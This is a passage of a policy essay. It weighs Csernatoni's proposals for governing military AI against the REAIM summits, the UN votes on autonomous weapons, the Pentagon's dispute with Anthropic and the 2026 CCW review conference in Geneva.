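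Csernatoni's remedy begins with accepting that "some targeting cycles must remain slow". She argues that military doctrine should treat the deliberative pause, the time a person needs to evaluate and override a recommendation, as an asset. She also wants enforceable red lines at the European level that cover a system's design, development, procurement, export and use in the field, without stifling the experimentation that gives armies an advantage.

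She doesn't say which cycles should stay slow, what the red lines would forbid or who would enforce them. A few months later, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) were more specific about cyber operations in *When AI Agents Attack*. They want red lines on autonomous operations against civilian critical infrastructure, hospitals and systems such as nuclear command and control. High-risk deployments would need political approval and a documented risk assessment. A similar rule for targeting might forbid any strike on a person based only on a software score.

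### Missile defence and strikes on people

Slower targeting could also lead to deaths, because an army that pauses while its enemy does not may lose soldiers or fail to stop an attack that kills civilians. The strength of this objection depends on the target.

Pausing for human deliberation makes very little sense when a ballistic missile is incoming. Its defenders have only minutes, every second of delay adds to the danger for the people below, and shooting it down normally kills nobody. A pause does make good sense when an army is considering killing a man because software has linked him to an armed group. The army may well get another chance at him, but if the software is wrong, the attack kills an innocent person and perhaps his family.

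Csernatoni seems to accept this, since she lists missile defence among the benefits of AI and Lavender among the harms. But her 2024 call to prohibit LAWS contains no exception for air defence. On the usual description of LAWS, the ban could cover a battery that detects and fires at incoming missiles by itself. She wanted the ban because she thought a human should always carry out "lethal actions", which suggests that she had attacks on people in mind.

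Part of the difficulty is defining LAWS. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), a post on European approaches published at West Point, the US military academy, defines them as weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. This would exclude an air-defence battery under proper supervision. The Defence Fund's rule also excludes such a battery, but because the rule covers only strikes against humans.

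It therefore makes sense to have different rules for targeting missiles and people. Air defences could fire at missiles automatically while people supervise them and can switch them off, but a strike on a person would need an individual human judgement. Some cases would still be hard. An air-defence system can mistake an airliner for a threat, so firing at anything that might carry people calls for more caution. And while an army has time to deliberate over an attack it plans from a list, soldiers under artillery fire may need to hit the gun crew within seconds, and a pause could get them killed.

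Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that if attackers use AI to move faster in cyberspace, defenders need it too, to spot and contain intrusions in time.

### Money without a stated purpose

In June 2026 Csernatoni returned to the complaint she had made three years earlier. The EU was rapidly funding drones, missile defence, satellite protection and the defence of its eastern border, she argued, but it still had not made clear which conflicts it was preparing for, what military effects it wanted or which political limits it would keep. "A shield is a posture, not a strategy," she wrote. She wanted the EU's forthcoming security strategy to state plainly what the new technology was for.

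Csernatoni also has to account for Europe's dependence on the United States. She notes that by some estimates the EU imports around 80% of its digital infrastructure, and European forces often rely on American platforms and data. Csernatoni and Pawlak reported in July that a US export-control order had required the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, which in effect disabled the models for every customer. They also take the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning that Washington can pressure a supplier over its safeguards. A European rule on human control is less effective if a decision in Washington can change or disable the software it covers.

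Csernatoni considers full self-sufficiency neither affordable nor desirable. She wants the EU to work out which sensitive functions need European computing power and models, and which can rely on trusted partners. Even so, replacing American systems soon would mean building European ones quickly, while her safeguards would require more testing and review. She does not say which should take priority when speed and safeguards conflict.

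She also reports that several national governments are wary of defence projects led by the Commission. They insist that choices about military capabilities belong to member states and NATO, and some ask whether the EU needs another strategy at all. This is a problem for her case because national governments have kept the power to decide which wars to prepare for. She responds by proposing a narrower role for the EU. It would shape the industrial, technological and regulatory conditions for European defence and decide, before Europe has a military "capable of machine-speed war", which forms of human judgement and accountability to protect.

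## The talks from 2024 to 2026 compared with her account

Csernatoni's main article came out in July 2024, two months before the second REAIM summit. Since then governments have held two summits, passed several UN resolutions and finished a conference in Geneva without adopting any binding rule on military AI. This outcome fits her verdict on the early initiatives but fits her explanations less well, and it raises doubts about her hope that the EU will lead. She wrote before nearly all of these events, so the comparison is an outside judgement.

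### Fewer signatures at each summit

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed its Blueprint for Action. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. Like the Call to Action from The Hague, the Blueprint is non-binding, but it covers practical matters such as risk assessment and human involvement in more detail.

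Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. About 85 states attended, and 35 endorsed the outcome document, which affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourages states to test their systems and train the people who use them. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Britain endorsed it, but the United States and China did not.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
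|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | 57 to just over 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 | No | No |

Csernatoni's phrase "nonbinding coalitions of the willing" fits the 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña better than the 2023 summit in The Hague. But she had also recommended REAIM as one of the places where the EU should build its coalition, partly because it was more inclusive than the American declaration. The best evidence for that in 2023 was China's signature. In 2026 REAIM was still open to everyone, but the two largest military powers, the United States and China, both declined to sign even a nonbinding text. In April 2026 Csernatoni wrote that international efforts in general "are lagging or do not have enforcement teeth".

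### Large majorities in New York

Her criticism that the UN discussed military AI almost entirely in terms of LAWS is now out of date. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea, the hosts of the first two REAIM summits, proposed a resolution on AI in the military domain as a whole, which the General Assembly adopted by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. A second version passed the First Committee in November 2025 by 166 to 5, again with 5 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. States then held informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva in June 2026. This wider agenda has yet to produce any rules, and informal exchanges could not have done so.

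A narrower resolution, on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, divided states much more. It demanded that humans keep control and oversight until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The General Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United Nations lists France, Britain, Israel, Russia and the United States among the nine opponents. The United States had dropped a similar clause from its Political Declaration in 2023.

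The First Committee's votes on LAWS have been fairly flat, though campaigners often present the Assembly's votes as growing momentum. In the committee, 164 states voted in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*), 156 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*) and 163 in autumn 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). In the plenary, votes in favour rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024 (forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*). In December 2025, the UN General Assembly recorded 164 in favour and 6 against, with 7 abstentions. But 26 members did not vote in the 2023 plenary, so much of the increase may only reflect better attendance.

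The General Assembly's resolutions became stronger between 2023 and 2025, while roughly the same number of states voted for them. In 2023 the Assembly asked for a report. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York for the following year that were open to all UN members, including those outside the CCW, and the 2025 resolution called on the CCW to finish its work with a view to future negotiations. This is mild evidence against Csernatoni's picture of abstract norms making no progress, although the Assembly still left the drafting to a body where any member could block it.

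### The United States changes course

The Biden administration had recruited more than fifty states to the Political Declaration. Under President Trump, the United States voted against both AI resolutions in 2025 and did not endorse the A Coruña text. Because the declaration is non-binding, the new administration could ignore it without formally withdrawing, so the country's votes are a better guide to American policy than the declaration is.

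Csernatoni calls this "abdication". She is right about voluntary norms, because the US government promoted them most actively but now puts little effort into them and opposes similar ones. The term fits binding rules less well, because the Biden administration had resisted those too.

Her main evidence is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic insisted on guardrails against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. In early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a company's products in defence contracts. The message, Csernatoni writes, is that "normative constraints on military AI are obstacles to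 innovation".

On a narrower reading, the Pentagon is asking for every lawful use, so it still accepts the limits set by law and objects only to extra limits set by a company. Csernatoni should have some sympathy with that position, because in 2024 she worried about OpenAI deciding for itself what military work to permit. Anthropic was also deciding for itself, though she preferred the result. Her two positions are consistent if public authorities write the limits, which is what she wants in Europe.

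Still, the Pentagon could have just bought its software from someone else. It also penalized the company for asking for such limits by designating it a risk, and other suppliers will have noticed. Her reading is more convincing on this point.

She also wrote, prematurely, that the dispute had "ended" with the designation. Anthropic sued in March 2026. A federal judge in California provisionally suspended the government's measures later that month, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a parallel designation.

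### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Netherlands chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026 and drafted a "rolling text" of possible rules, which it revised after each session. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 states that the text was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the report as a text defining LAWS, though a definition in an expert group's report is not legally binding. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the report "significantly watered down" but noted that it still allowed for a decision in November.

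That decision fell to the CCW's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. The UN and the Red Cross had said in August that it "offers the clearest path available" to binding rules, Fortune (2026) reported. On 22 October a group of 50 states led by Ireland proposed that experts negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and hand a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting.

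Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the conference. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) describes this as a dispute over the rights of observers. Delegations had to cancel some formal meetings and continued informally behind closed doors. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to an NPR report cited in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

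*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the drafting. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his commentary is partisan, but his description of the result agrees with the news agencies'. At the start of the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted it within one year. The wording then changed as follows.

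| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
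| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly rejected the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegates were said to lack instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Under the text states adopted, an expert group will report back in 2028, but whether the instrument will be legally binding remains undecided. Reuters reported in *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel.

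Campaigners called this a failure, and it was one relative to what the majority wanted, but it was a small advance on the previous mandate. Since 2023 the group's task had been to "consider and formulate" a "set of elements of an instrument", as quoted by the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025). Now it is to write the instrument itself. Some delegations tried during the week to restore "consider and formulate" but failed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

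Csernatoni's 2024 term "watered-down" accurately describes what happened to the text that Friday night, but her explanation fits less well. She put rivalry between the United States and China first among the obstacles, but in Geneva the United States and Russia weakened the text, arguing on the same side. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Neither the diplomats nor Reuters named China among the opponents. Rivalry between the United States and China does not easily explain why Britain or Israel resisted. A shared reluctance among military powers fits better, as it did in the GGE in 2023.

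### What European governments did

European states did much of the work. The Netherlands ran the expert group for three years, Austria sponsored the LAWS resolutions in New York, and Spain hosted A Coruña. Ireland led the October group of 50, which France, Germany and Italy joined. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were also among seven countries that proposed negotiations on a binding treaty before the conference. These examples seem to support Csernatoni's case for European leadership, but they don't prove it on their own.

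The governments split when they had to make a concrete choice. According to the Politico report that Stanciuc relays, France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. A month earlier, both had asked for a strict negotiating mandate. They may have been looking for a compromise that Russia and the United States could accept, since the majority moved in the same direction on Friday night. Ireland, Belgium and Austria also softened their positions in the final hours because, as a Brazilian diplomat explained, they were afraid of leaving with nothing. This was a tactical retreat under the consensus rule, so it is weak evidence of what they would do elsewhere.

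France would be harder to persuade. It has nuclear weapons and a large arms industry, and it voted against the resolution on AI in nuclear command. It is willing to sign principles and support talks, but it has been more careful about texts that could restrict its own forces. Csernatoni's proposed EU strategy to prohibit LAWS would need French support, and little that happened in 2025 and 2026 suggests it could get it.

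The EU as an institution was in an even weaker position. It is not a party to the CCW and attends only as an observer, and Russia kept the observers out. Its member states could lead in Geneva, but the EU could not be sure of a seat. Its institutions might still coordinate positions beforehand or set rules for European arms purchases, but neither would have changed what happened in the Geneva talks.

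### Three routes to a treaty

States that want binding rules could stay in the CCW until 2028. Its members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, so a protocol they accepted would apply to many of the armies most likely to field these weapons. But each of them can refuse again in 2028, or argue until then over what "elaborate" means. António Guterres, who wanted a binding treaty by 2026, leaves office at the end of the year. Elke Schwarz, Csernatoni's co-author, says in Løvold's report that the result "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework".

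The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by a vote after three states had blocked consensus, and in 2016 it launched the negotiations that led to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The votes on LAWS look large enough for this, but fewer states support stronger commitments. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution, around 100 supported binding rules in Geneva, and 50 put their names to the October timetable. The comparison is rough because these groups come from bodies of different sizes, but the 163 votes can't all be counted as support for a treaty.

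Willing governments could also negotiate on their own, as they did over anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after CCW talks had disappointed them. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials now favour a process outside the UN framework. Such a process would be the quickest way to a clear prohibition, since nobody could veto the text, and European states could form the core of the group. This option is the closest to the coalition Csernatoni proposed.

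The drawback is that the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out. Without them, a treaty would restrain the weapons that most worry its supporters only indirectly, through stigma and through suppliers in member countries. Its own members might also leave. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all EU members, moved to leave the landmine treaty because Russia had never accepted it and they wanted mines to defend their borders. Governments that gave up landmines and then changed their minds will be slow to give up autonomous drones, which are far more useful to them.

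That is a reason for a narrow treaty, limited to weapons that pick out individual people and attack them without human judgement. Poland or Finland would give up much less under it than under a ban on all autonomous weapons, and EU governments have already accepted a similar limit in the rules of the European Defence Fund.
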